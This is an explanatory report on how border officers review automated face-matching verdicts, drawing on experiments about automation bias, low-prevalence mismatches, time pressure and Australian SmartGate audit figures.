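The three-day course focused on feature-by-feature comparison. Its trainees scored 93% on the Glasgow test but only 72% on the casework images, about the same as the control group's 71%. The casework images included poor CCTV stills, which may not contain enough detail to compare features closely. A passport photograph and a decent gate picture contain more, so the course might help border staff more than the casework result suggests. But the Glasgow pictures were taken minutes apart, whereas passport photographs can be years old.

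Other kinds of training have had mixed results. Lander and colleagues report that classifying faces by shape did not help, but telling people after each answer whether they were right often did. Some of the best results came from very short experiments, in which people may only have learned how similar two faces should look before they answer "same". One programme that lasted several days improved accuracy by just 5%, and the gain did not extend to new faces.

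Better evidence supports making people compare individual features before they decide. Facial examiners, specialists who do this slowly, often for criminal investigations, tend to be more accurate than untrained people. Towler and colleagues caution that examiners may have been more talented already, and that they also get mentoring and feedback that a short course can't supply. But Lander and colleagues report that novices also improved when researchers required them to compare features first. In one exercise, people rated the similarity of 11 features, including the ears, eyes and nose, before they answered. An officer could hardly do that for every passenger, but might manage it for the few whose faces a gate has flagged.

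## How the machine's verdict changes the reviewer's judgement

The passport officers in Sydney had only the two faces to compare. But an officer who reviews an alert at a gate already knows that the machine found a poor match, and an officer who monitors the gates knows that nearly everyone passes. This knowledge can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's verdict more than the evidence warrants. A reviewer can also wrongly overrule the machine, as the officer who cleared Nolan did. Since 2018 psychologists have studied both mistakes by showing people pairs of faces next to a verdict that is sometimes wrong.

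### Students and misleading labels

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments at the University of Kent, each with 30 undergraduates. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. One picture in each pair was a posed photograph and the other came from a student ID card. A coloured label imitated the screens that gate operators use: green for "same", red for "different" and yellow for "unresolved". The researchers set the labels themselves, without using software to compare the faces, so that 60% were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved.

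In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels because some were wrong. In the second, they said most labels were right but told the students to check each pair carefully. The percentages below are the shares of pairs that students judged correctly.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Label right | Label "unresolved" | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
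| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Wrong labels made students somewhat less accurate even when they were trying to ignore the labels, and less accurate still when they were using them. The most worrying result for a border is that students caught only 48% of mismatched pairs labelled "same", compared with 69% when the label gave no verdict. A mismatched pair labelled "same" is the laboratory equivalent of an impostor whom the machine has falsely matched.

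The third experiment encouraged students to rely on the labels. For the first third of the pairs, the screen showed whether each answer was right, and students saw no wrong labels until the final third. Wrong labels then reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points on same-person pairs and by 39 on mismatched pairs. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 30 judgements, one per student. But across both kinds of pair, these students did clearly worse on wrongly labelled faces than the students who had tried to ignore the labels.

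The students also rejected many correct labels. Even when the label was right, those who were checking the labels got 15% of the same-person pairs and 30% of the mismatched pairs wrong. Fysh and Bindemann suggest that some had noticed misleading labels early on and become wary of the rest.

### Seeing less, or demanding more evidence

A reviewer who does worse after a wrong verdict may be looking at the faces less carefully, or she may see them as well as before but need stronger evidence to contradict the machine. Sensitivity and criterion, the two measures used for the passport-page experiments, can distinguish these possibilities.

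Here, a hit is a mismatched pair that the reviewer calls a mismatch, and a false alarm is a same-person pair that she calls a mismatch. If *H* is the share of mismatched pairs that are hits and *F* is the share of same-person pairs that are false alarms, sensitivity is still *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion is still *C* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A positive *C* now means that the reviewer leans towards "match". If a hit were instead a same-person pair called a match, and a false alarm a mismatched pair called a match, *d′* would be the same but *C* would have the opposite sign. Published studies use both definitions, so their criterion values are easy to misread.

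Suppose a reviewer judges many pairs, some without a verdict and some after the machine has given one. These figures are invented.

| Machine's verdict | Hits | False alarms | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| "Match" | 65% | 10% | 0.39 | −1.28 | 1.67 | +0.45 |
| "Mismatch" | 90% | 35% | 1.28 | −0.39 | 1.67 | −0.45 |

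For the second row, *d′* is 0.39 − (−1.28) = 1.67, and *C* is −½ × (0.39 − 1.28), or about +0.45. The reviewer's ability to tell the faces apart (*d′*) is nearly the same in all three rows. Only her criterion (*C*) shifts, but this has a considerable effect on travellers. If the machine has falsely matched 100 impostors, she catches 65 of them, instead of the 80 she would have caught without its verdict. If it has wrongly flagged 100 genuine travellers, she rejects 35 instead of 20.

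*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found this pattern in real people. The researchers recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who had judged two easy pairs of celebrities correctly. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on paper, using a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. About a third saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, either "same person" or "different people". The researchers attributed the labels to a computer for some volunteers and to a human for others. The labels were right half the time, so they were useless as advice.

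Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the mismatched pairs labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different", compared with 19% when there was no label. Their sensitivity was 1.24 after "same", 1.38 after "different" and 1.39 without a label, differences that could be due to chance. The labels had a clear effect on their criterion, which differed by 0.22 between the two. Around the middle of the scale, this was enough to move an answer by a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. The invented reviewer is more easily swayed than these volunteers, as her criterion moves by 0.90, about four times as far.

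Whether volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a person made almost no difference. Compared with the "different" label, the "same" label raised false acceptances by about nine percentage points when they thought a computer had written it and by about eight when they thought a person had. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. A colleague's verdict might therefore sway a reviewer as much as a machine's, in which case automation bias is partly a bias towards any earlier answer.

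Two years later, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, used much the same test to study faces that are harder to judge. They covered the lower half of one face in each pair with a digital mask. The criterion differed by 0.21 between the two labels when the faces were bare, close to the earlier result, and by 0.45 when one was masked. With masks, participants accepted 33% of the mismatched pairs labelled "same" and 13% of those labelled "different". Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but they were just as confident as those who saw bare faces.

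In a second study, the researchers told some of the 497 participants that the computer was right 65% of the time and others 95%. It was again right half the time. The criterion moved by 0.16 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, even though the faces were masked. Barragan and colleagues conclude that reviewers rely less on a machine if they know it makes errors. That is plausible, but the difference from the earlier masked group was clearly significant only for people told 65%. A border agency with a good system would give its staff a figure well above 95%.

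### When the machine is usually right

Labels that are wrong a quarter or half of the time do not represent a modern gate well. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) used much more accurate advice. They ran five experiments with people living in Britain, recruited online, and took the verdicts from a real face-matching network. The network had judged all 168 of the test's pairs correctly, so they reversed its verdict on a few pairs close to its threshold, where it would probably have failed first.

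Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the machine's verdict on the screen. A control group judged both sets alone. In all but one experiment, the researchers told participants exactly how often the machine would be right. They also asked participants to correct the machine when they thought it was wrong.

In the first experiment, the machine was right on 82 of the 84 pairs (97.6%). The 53 people who saw its verdicts improved their accuracy from 75.5% to 83.5%, and their sensitivity rose from 1.67 to 2.34. The 46 people in the control group stayed at about 75% accuracy. Correct verdicts helped most on the pairs that people found hardest. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the mismatched pairs that the machine got wrong, but there were only two of these.

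In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) also found that people did better with the machine's help. They tested 110 Londoners, who judged each pair of pictures alone and then again with the system's output. The system made no errors on these pictures, and the researchers did not add any. Participants' sensitivity rose by about the same amount whether they saw only a verdict or a similarity score, but those who saw only verdicts leaned further towards "match", in a test where nine in ten pairs matched.

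These gains and Howard and colleagues' finding that labels left sensitivity unchanged can both be true, as the invented reviewer shows. She judges 90% of pairs correctly when the machine is right and 65% when it is wrong. If the machine is right half the time, she averages 77.5%, a little below the 80% she manages alone. She matches that 80% when the machine is right 60% of the time. With a machine that is right 97.6% of the time, she reaches 89.4%, and her sensitivity across all the pairs is about 2.5, compared with 1.68 alone.

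The reviewer is no better at comparing faces than before, but her score rises because she now leans towards the correct answer nearly every time. Howard and colleagues calculated sensitivity separately for each label, which excludes this gain, and their labels were too inaccurate to produce it anyway. Carragher and Hancock calculated sensitivity across all the verdicts together, which includes the gain. The same change in a reviewer's behaviour can therefore appear as a bias in one study and an improvement in the other. Pooling the verdicts also explains why Carragher and Hancock saw no effect of the machine on the overall criterion, since half its verdicts pushed people one way and half the other.

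### Do a person and a machine together beat the machine?

In every experiment with a highly accurate machine, the average participant did better with the machine's help but still worse than the machine alone.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the machine | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| 2022, verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
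| 2024, verdict only | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

The last row comes from *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), which tested 160 Americans online. Each judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the machine. In Mueller and colleagues' study, no participant scored 100%, although they could have done so by copying the system, which they knew had been right more than 99.9% of the time in earlier tests.

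Reviewers do worse than the machine mostly because they overrule its correct verdicts. In the first 2022 experiment, participants made an average of about 14 errors on 84 pairs. The machine had made only two, so at least 12 of the participants' errors must have come from overruling correct verdicts. In the 2024 figures, participants corrected an average of 1.1 of the machine's two errors but overruled 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts, a net increase of about 1.5 errors.

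This was despite some real skill at spotting errors. Participants rejected 55% of the wrong verdicts and only 7% of the right ones, but there were 19 times as many right ones to spoil. Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of right verdicts that she overrules. The pair beats the machine only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

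If the machine gets 5% of its verdicts wrong and the reviewer corrects 55% of those errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she overrules less than 2.9% of the right verdicts. If the machine is wrong once in a thousand times and she still corrects 55% of its errors, that limit falls to about one in 1,800. The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, unless she becomes much more selective about when to step in.

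That sum counts all errors as equally bad, which a border agency would not do. A reviewer who stops ten genuine travellers for every impostor she catches makes the accuracy figure worse, but the agency might accept this. The experiments also gave people no information that the machine lacked. An officer in the hall can examine the passport and ask questions, so the results are a stronger argument against having people review two still pictures than against having an officer there.

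Carragher and Hancock describe earlier studies in which averaging the independent judgements of people and machines gave higher accuracy than either achieved alone. A reviewer who has already seen the machine's verdict cannot provide an independent judgement. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared the 2022 results with statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their evidence. According to Mueller and colleagues, people's performance resembled some of the least efficient models.

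Some reviewers do much better than average, however. In the 2024 experiment, 37 of the 160 participants beat the machine, and 15 of them got every pair right. Another 37 matched its 95% accuracy. Eight of those accepted every verdict, while another eight corrected both of the machine's errors but overruled two correct verdicts. The participants who matched or beat the machine averaged 85.7% when working alone, against 79.2% for the rest. People who trusted the machine also tended to do better with its help.

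An agency might want to recruit reviewers like the 15, but a single session with two machine errors is too little evidence that they could do it again. Three other participants had scored 100% alone but made one, two and three errors with the machine's help.

### Why reviewers miss errors and reject correct verdicts

Reviewers often fail to correct the machine's mistakes partly because people and machines tend to find the same pairs difficult. Carragher and Hancock report that people were less accurate on pairs that the machine found difficult, so when it makes a mistake, the reviewer often has trouble judging the pair too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one of their experiments the machine erred only on pairs that people usually got right, with an average accuracy above 89%, and participants still often failed to correct it. They did no better overall than people whose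 machine had erred on harder pairs.

People and machines also agree only partly on how similar two faces are, which may explain why reviewers reject correct verdicts. Mueller and colleagues asked 111 other people to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. Among same-person pairs, the correlation between these ratings and the system's scores was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People therefore saw little resemblance in some same-person pairs that the system scored as similar. A reviewer who sees one of these pairs next to a "match" verdict may reasonably think the system has made a mistake.

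Participants even seemed to expect that, with the machine's help, they would do worse than the machine would alone. Before the assisted half of the 2024 experiment, they knew the machine would be right 95% of the time, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5%. Only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it. The low predictions are odd, because participants could have scored 95% by always agreeing with the machine. Carragher and colleagues suggest that they may have disregarded its overall accuracy when they judged individual pairs.

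#### Trust

Trust is the simplest explanation for differences between reviewers. In the 2024 experiment, 130 participants said they trusted the machine to help them and 30 said they did not. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among the others. But the trusting participants did worse when the machine was wrong. Without its verdict, both groups got about 1.6 of two such pairs right. With it, the trusting participants got 1.06 right and the others 1.33.

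The study mainly measured trust by subtracting people's confidence in themselves from their trust in the machine. This difference correlated moderately (0.32) with how much of their possible improvement they achieved. Mueller and colleagues found no such link, but they asked ten general questions about attitudes to AI. Someone may dislike the spread of AI and still think a particular system is good at matching faces.

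Neither study can show that trust caused the difference, because people came with their own attitudes. A better test would randomly assign reviewers a machine that had been reliable or unreliable in practice, then compare how they treated identical verdicts. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment came close, but it both removed the early errors and added feedback, so either change could have made students rely more on the labels.

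#### Less effort

Reviewers may also look less carefully once they have an answer. Fysh and Bindemann thought that their labels might have drawn attention away from the faces. If so, sensitivity should fall when a label is present, but Howard and colleagues found no clear fall. That counts against the explanation only for volunteers who judged 12 pairs with no time limit. An officer who has watched gates for an hour may behave differently, and the title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* suggests that hurried reviewers rely more on the machine.

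Researchers could test more directly whether reviewers still compare the faces by recording where they look and for how long, or by labelling photos of two obviously different people a "match". A reviewer who was still comparing the faces would overrule that verdict however much she trusted the machine, so accepting it would suggest that she had stopped.

#### Sensible weighting of a good adviser

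The third possibility is that people lean on the machine because it is sensible to do so. A verdict from a good machine is evidence about the pair, and anyone who wants to be right as often as possible should use it. If half the pairs are mismatched, both kinds of error matter equally, and the machine's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's own, the best criterion after a verdict is

*C* = ln(odds that the pair matches, given the verdict) ÷ *d′*

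If a machine is right 95% of the time, its "match" verdict makes the odds of a true match 19 to 1. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.68 should then move her criterion to +1.75, which is the natural logarithm of 19 (2.94) divided by her sensitivity. The hypothetical reviewer moved hers to only +0.45, which would suit a machine that was right about 68% of the time, so by this standard she relies on the machine far too little.

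But if she did move to +1.75, she would catch only about 18% of the mismatched pairs that the machine had wrongly passed. Together, she and the machine would be right about 95.5% of the time, half a percentage point more than the machine alone. A reviewer who is trying to be right as often as possible can therefore miss four in five of the machine's false matches without being lazy or gullible. An agency that employs her to catch impostors needs her to be more suspicious, and has to accept that she will stop more genuine travellers.

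The formula also offers a less alarming explanation of the mask experiment. A reviewer should rely more on the same advice when her own sensitivity is lower, and masks reduced average sensitivity from about 1.7 to about 0.93. A reviewer who gave the labels the same weight as before would have shifted her criterion by about 0.38 with masks, compared with 0.21 without them. The actual shift with masks was 0.45, so most of the increase could have been a reasonable response to harder pictures.

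People adjusted too little for differences in the machine's stated accuracy. Someone who believes a machine is right 95% of the time should move their decision criterion almost five times as far as someone who believes it is right 65% of the time. In Barragan and colleagues' second study, participants moved it only about 1.6 times as far. The computer was actually right half the time, and participants may have sensed that it was less accurate than they had been told, since their trust in it fell during the test. A fairer test would use machines that are as accurate as the researchers claim.

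### Who took part

None of these experiments tested border officers. The participants were undergraduates in Kent, members of the public from the Washington area, and people in Britain and the United States who take part in online studies for small payments. The passport staff mentioned earlier searched lists of faces that software had selected, but the software did not give them a verdict on a single pair of faces to accept or reject.

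The Sydney officers matched faces about as well as the general population, so there is little reason to expect officers at a gate to notice much that these participants missed. It is harder to guess how much they would rely on the machine. They use the same system for months, which could increase their trust. In the 2024 experiment, average trust in the machine rose from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10 after only 40 pairs, and 14 of the 30 people who had distrusted it said afterwards that they trusted that it had helped them. But officers know that letting an impostor through could be serious, whereas participants lose nothing by missing a mismatched pair. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this knowledge might make officers less inclined to say "match", and propose testing this with police and Border Force staff.

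## What happens when almost every alert is a false alarm

In many of the experiments on automated advice, half the pairs of faces showed different people, but at a border hardly any do. Impostors are so rare that even an accurate gate stops far more genuine travellers than impostors, so the officer who reviews its alerts spends nearly all her time clearing innocent people. This rarity lowers the chance that an alert is correct, and it may also change how carefully she looks at the next face.

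### An invented million travellers

Suppose a million travellers use a set of gates and 100 of them are impostors. The machine raises an alert on 1% of the genuine travellers and on 95 of the impostors.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine travellers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Impostors | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| All travellers | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts concern an impostor, about one in 106. The alerts still have value, because a traveller who sets one off is about 94 times as likely to be an impostor as a traveller picked at random, and more than 1,800 times as likely as one the gate let through.

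The Sydney passport officers whom White and colleagues tested wrongly accepted 14% of false photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of genuine ones. A reviewer with the same error rates would clear about 13 of the 95 flagged impostors and stop the other 82, along with about 600 genuine travellers. Only about one in eight of the people rejected by both the gate and the reviewer would therefore be an impostor. The true proportion could well be lower, because the genuine travellers whom a gate flags tend to be those who look least like their photographs.

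This reviewer makes 613 errors and is right about 94% of the time, while a colleague who cleared every alert without looking would make 95 errors and be right 99% of the time. The careful reviewer does a better job only if the agency considers a missed impostor at least seven times as bad as a wrongly stopped traveller. Most agencies presumably do, but an officer who judges herself by how often she is right would score higher by clearing every alert.

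### More misses when mismatches are rare

The 14% miss rate comes from a test in which half the applicants were impostors. It would probably be higher at a real alert desk, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs when staff search baggage X-rays for weapons or medical scans for tumours.

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, tested whether people miss more face mismatches when mismatches are rare. Participants saw a face beside an identity card and decided, with no time limit, whether the two pictures showed the same person. For some participants half the pairs were mismatched, and for others only 10% were. The miss rate was roughly twice as high when mismatches were rare. Mueller and colleagues report that it rose from 25% to nearly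 50%. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, which summarises the same work together with later experiments, reports a rise from 20% to 45%.

Among the invented travellers, a miss rate of 45 to 50% means the reviewer clears 43 to 47 of the 95 flagged impostors instead of 13. Including the five whom the machine passed, about half of all the impostors get in. This estimate may be too high, since Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed more mismatches than the Sydney officers even when mismatches were common. If the rarity of mismatches doubled the officers' own miss rate to 28%, they would clear about 27.

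Neither estimate is a forecast, because the experiments used a mismatch rate of 10%, while fewer than 1% of the alerts in the invented example involve an impostor. Nobody knows whether the miss rate keeps rising as mismatches become rarer than they were in the experiments.

### Shifted criterion or hasty search

Researchers have proposed two causes. One is a shifted criterion, where the viewer demands stronger evidence before saying "mismatch". The other is hasty search, where the viewer stops comparing the faces before reaching the feature that would have exposed the impostor.

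Requiring reviewers to slow down might help those who search hastily, but it would do little for those who see the differences between a traveler's face and the passport photo and explain them away.

Response times offer some support for hasty search. In experiments by Papesh and her colleagues, people answered faster when they missed a mismatch than when they caught one. But they may have answered quickly because the two people looked so alike that they saw no reason to continue. And if haste were the whole cause, a second look should have corrected most of the errors. The effect persisted when Papesh and Goldinger let participants correct their answers, asked them how certain they were, or allowed them to look again.

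Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, separated the two causes more directly. In their first experiment, 91 students judged 140 pairs in which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatched. As mismatches became rarer, the students caught fewer of them but also wrongly rejected fewer genuine pairs. A shifted criterion would produce this pattern, whereas students who were just looking less carefully would be expected to do worse on both. The criterion changed with the mismatch rate, but the standard measure of sensitivity did not. A finer measure, based on the students' confidence, showed slightly poorer discrimination at both 20% and 80% than at 50%, so the rarity of mismatches can't be the explanation.

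Those pictures were easy to match because both pictures of each person came from the same day. In two further experiments, the pictures were taken at least six months apart in one and at least a year apart in the other. The low-prevalence effect was stronger in these experiments, and both criterion and sensitivity contributed to it. This is a concern for passport checks, where the photograph is often much older.

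### Why feedback can make things worse

Feedback on errors works poorly when mismatches are rare, although earlier research on training found that it often improves face matching. Papesh and her colleagues found that neither warnings after errors nor instructions to deliberate carefully made much difference. In later experiments by Weatherford and colleagues, feedback made the low-prevalence effect worse.

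A likely reason is that people learn two things from feedback. They learn how much one face can vary between photographs and how alike two strangers can look, which should help. They also learn how often the answer is "mismatch". This does no harm when half the pairs are mismatched, but when nearly all of them match, it encourages people to stop answering "mismatch", which may outweigh the benefit.

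### Experiments that did not find the effect

In an earlier set of experiments, however, people detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or half of the pairs, even when the researchers improved the viewing conditions. This result can't be dismissed, because 2% is closer to the situation at an alert desk than Papesh and Goldinger's 10%. But at that rate a hundred pairs include only two mismatches, so an experiment needs a great many participants to measure the miss rate precisely.

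In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) varied the share of mismatched pairs in a task where people had a machine's advice. The share did not affect how often participants were right, but it did bias their answers. Both can happen because one kind of error can rise as the other falls. If 10 pairs in 100 are mismatched, a viewer who misses two more of them and wrongly rejects two fewer of the other 90 gets the same number right, but at a border she would let in two more impostors.

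There is fairly strong evidence that rare mismatches make people more inclined to say "match". It is much less certain how many extra impostors this lets through, and the number seems to depend on how hard the pictures are to compare.

### Good advice when mismatches are rare

A gate's result could in principle offset the low-prevalence effect by drawing reviewers' attention to the few suspicious pairs. The closest test of this is the London experiments by Mueller and colleagues, which used a machine that made no errors.

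The researchers assembled 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix followed London's census. Only 16 pairs were mismatched, and participants knew to expect about 10%. They rated each pair from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same"), then saw the machine's output and rated the pair again. Fifty-four participants saw a similarity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5. The other 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

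The two kinds of advice improved accuracy about equally but differed in what they did to people's confidence. To measure this, the researchers divided each change in a rating by the largest change that was still possible. If *r*₀ is the rating without the machine and *r*₁ the rating with it, then:

change = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ (6 − *r*₀) if the rating rose

change = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ (*r*₀ − 1) if the rating fell

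Someone who moved from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") had therefore made half the possible change.

People who saw the machine's scores adjusted their ratings more the further the score was from the threshold. The correlation between the score and the adjustment was 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for mismatched pairs. People who saw only verdicts showed no such relationship, so a "match" raised their confidence as much when the score had barely reached the threshold as when it was very high.

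Advice could mislead a reviewer here, since the machine is more likely to be wrong about a pair close to the threshold. But the machine made no mistakes in this test, so misplaced confidence could not have led anyone to accept a wrong verdict. Kokje and colleagues used a real algorithm that was wrong about 7% of the time. In their experiments, similarity scores slightly improved overall accuracy and made people more certain, but did not help them reject the algorithm's wrong verdicts.

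The verdicts also affected how people judged pairs before they saw the machine's answer. Participants who received only verdicts were leaning towards "match" within the first 40 pairs, and the lean levelled off about halfway through. Those who received scores shifted later and less. Each verdict probably worked as feedback on the pair just judged, so after a long run of "match" verdicts, people came to expect another.

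Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing people only a verdict pushed them towards "match" and that agencies should always show the score. Their evidence supports the recommendation better than the claim about verdicts. In a further experiment, 111 people judged the same faces without a machine. They leaned towards "match" about as much as the people who saw verdicts, and the small difference could be due to chance. The people who saw scores leaned that way less than those without a machine. It therefore seems that rare mismatches produced the bias, scores reduced it, and verdicts left it roughly as it was. However, the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, but recruited them in the same way for separate experiments, run one after another.

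In the group that saw verdicts, people who were more accurate when working alone also achieved a larger share of the improvement open to them (a correlation of 0.37). Agencies therefore still have reason to choose reviewers who are good at matching faces, even when those reviewers will receive good advice.

An officer who reviews alerts sees only travellers whom the machine has rejected, nearly always by mistake. There appears to be no published experiment with advice of that kind. The machine in London mostly answered "match" and was always right, which is closer to what an officer sees when watching travellers whom the gate has passed.

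### How often real gates raise false alarms

The most detailed public figures come from Australia's SmartGate, an automated system that in 2011 served Australian and New Zealand passport holders at eight airports. Travellers put their passport in a kiosk and answered a few questions before going on to the gate.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Processing and Risk Assessing Incoming International Air Passengers* (2012) reports that the system referred 16.6% of the people who tried it in December 2011. More than half of these referrals were for failed face matches, which affected 8.6% of users. The rate of failed face matches stayed between 7.6% and 9.6% during 2011.

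In 2010–11, between 14% and 20% of passengers who tried SmartGate failed to get through. Gizmodo Australia reported a lower figure, saying that about 8% of people who used the gates ended up seeing an officer. In the audit, eight percentage points was the gap between the share of eligible passengers who tried SmartGate and the share who got through it. Fewer than half of eligible passengers tried it, so the same gap represents a much larger share of actual users.

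Nearly 2.2 million people tried SmartGate that year. At the December rate, some 186,000 of them would have failed the face match, or about 500 a day across the eight airports.

In a 2008 analysis, Customs found that most of the factors behind failed matches were innocent. Glasses, facial expressions, hairstyles and tilted heads made up 63% of them, and poor passport pictures another 8.7%. Brisbane stationed an officer at the gates to show people how to face the camera, and it had the lowest rate of failed face matches of any airport for two consecutive years.

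Customs could also have lowered the threshold. Its 2008 tests indicated that a slightly lower one would cut false rejections by a quarter and keep false acceptances well within the agency's target. Managers saw the proposal but did not adopt it. The auditors suggested that they reconsider, because by 2010 the gates were comfortably meeting their target for false acceptances but badly missing the one for false rejections.

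These figures are 15 years old, and the software has improved a great deal since. The table shows the results of different false-alarm rates for the invented million travellers, on the assumption that the machine still flags 95 of the 100 impostors.

| Genuine travellers flagged | Alerts | Share that concern an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (SmartGate, December 2011) | 86,086 | One in 906 |
| 1% (the invented example) | 10,094 | One in 106 |
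| 0.14% (best algorithm on NIST's visa and border pictures) | 1,495 | One in 16 |

A more accurate machine makes each alert far more informative, and one impostor in every 16 alerts is not much below the mismatch rate in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment. But few real gates are likely to be that accurate, and impostors may be much rarer than 100 in a million travellers. At American arrival desks, officers identified one impostor for roughly every 590 travellers they sent to secondary inspection after a mismatch.

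There seem to be no newer published referral rates for SmartGate. The Australian National Audit Office later published *Management of the SmartGate contracts*, but that audit's stated questions are about how the department manages the contracts and the contractors' performance.

### Learning to expect an innocent cause

An officer who reviews alerts soon learns their usual causes, such as a traveller having grown a beard or taken off glasses. When the officer notices such a change, she has an explanation for the alert, and it is nearly always correct. In the invented example, an officer has about a 15% chance of reviewing 200 alerts in a row without meeting an impostor.

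Feedback also pushes the officer towards dismissing alerts. If she doubts a genuine traveller, he produces a driving licence or answers a few questions, and she learns that she was too suspicious. An impostor she clears leaves undetected, so she remembers his alert as another false alarm.

Between March and October 2011, no passenger on two Royal Brunei flights into Melbourne got through Australia's SmartGate system, because Customs had entered the flight numbers in its schedule as BI051 and BI053 while the passenger records had BI51 and BI53. More than 19,000 eligible passengers arrived on those flights, but neither the airport's staff nor the SmartGate team in Canberra recognised the pattern until the auditors asked about it. The audit office attributes this to the number of flights, rotating shifts and the lack of automatic reports on anomalies. The pattern would also be easy to miss if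 staff had come to see gate rejections as normal, but the auditors did not investigate that.

The claim that false alarms make border officers less careful is an inference from laboratory work. No published study appears to have compared the same officers' decisions when alerts were mostly false and when they were not. Two studies of professionals come closer than the experiments with students. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found security professionals no better than other people at matching faces to ID, and suggest that these professionals may rely on digital aids, especially when fakes are rare. The German passport officers mentioned earlier did better than novices, but Mueller and colleagues note that officers with longer service did worse than those with shorter service. Years of false alarms could explain this difference,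 but so could better training for recent recruits, which is closer to the explanation that Mueller and colleagues favour.

Australia's customs agency did not track what happened to the people its gates rejected, so its records cannot show how often those rejections were false alarms. The agency's records on watchlist alerts are more complete. In June 2011, passengers' details matched watchlist entries 34,777 times, and officers dismissed 87.8% of the matches as the wrong person. Auditors saw officers do this quickly, usually without the passenger noticing a delay. But about one in eight of these alerts was correct, so an officer would regularly have seen one confirmed.

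There was no such count for face matches. When a gate rejected someone and an officer referred them for investigation, nobody regularly reported the result to Customs or linked it to the original rejection. Customs told the Australian National Audit Office in March 2012 that it was working with the immigration department to improve reporting of fraudulent passports detected after referral.

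## Time pressure, long shifts and distraction

An officer who expects the next alert to be false has little reason to look hard at the face in front of her, and her working conditions can make careful checking even harder. A referrals officer with a queue to clear has to decide quickly. A monitoring officer may have been watching a screen for two hours, and a roving officer often has to do somebody else's job as well as her own, such as giving travellers directions. An agency needs to know which of these pressures is causing mistakes, because allowing more time for each face doesn't help an officer who has lost concentration.

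### Deciding quickly

When people have no deadline, they typically take five or six seconds to decide whether two faces match. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the psychologists Alysha Hua, Peter Hancock and Daniel Carragher summarise several experiments that gave people less time. In one, people who saw the faces for a fifth of a second were right about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for those who had two seconds or no limit. In other tests, however, people did worse when they had to answer within two seconds than when they had eight or ten, and in a separate experiment they did worse with four seconds than with ten. Professional facial examiners were also less accurate when they saw the faces for two seconds instead of 30.

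None of those experiments included a machine's verdict, so Hua and colleagues ran one that did. In it, 129 people in the United States each judged 78 difficult pairs of faces, half of them mismatched. Each pair appeared for two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave a first answer, saw the machine's verdict and gave a final answer, without seeing the faces again. Neither answer had a time limit.

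The machine was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3%), and participants knew this. As in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the researchers had reversed a real network's verdicts on a few pairs, so each person saw two wrong verdicts at each speed. The table's accuracy figures for first answers are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Time to see the faces | First answers right | Final answers right | Improvement (percentage points) | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
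|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

People judging alone were less accurate under time pressure, and help from the automated system recovered more than half of that loss. At every speed, people with its help still scored much lower than the 92.3% they would have achieved by always agreeing with it.

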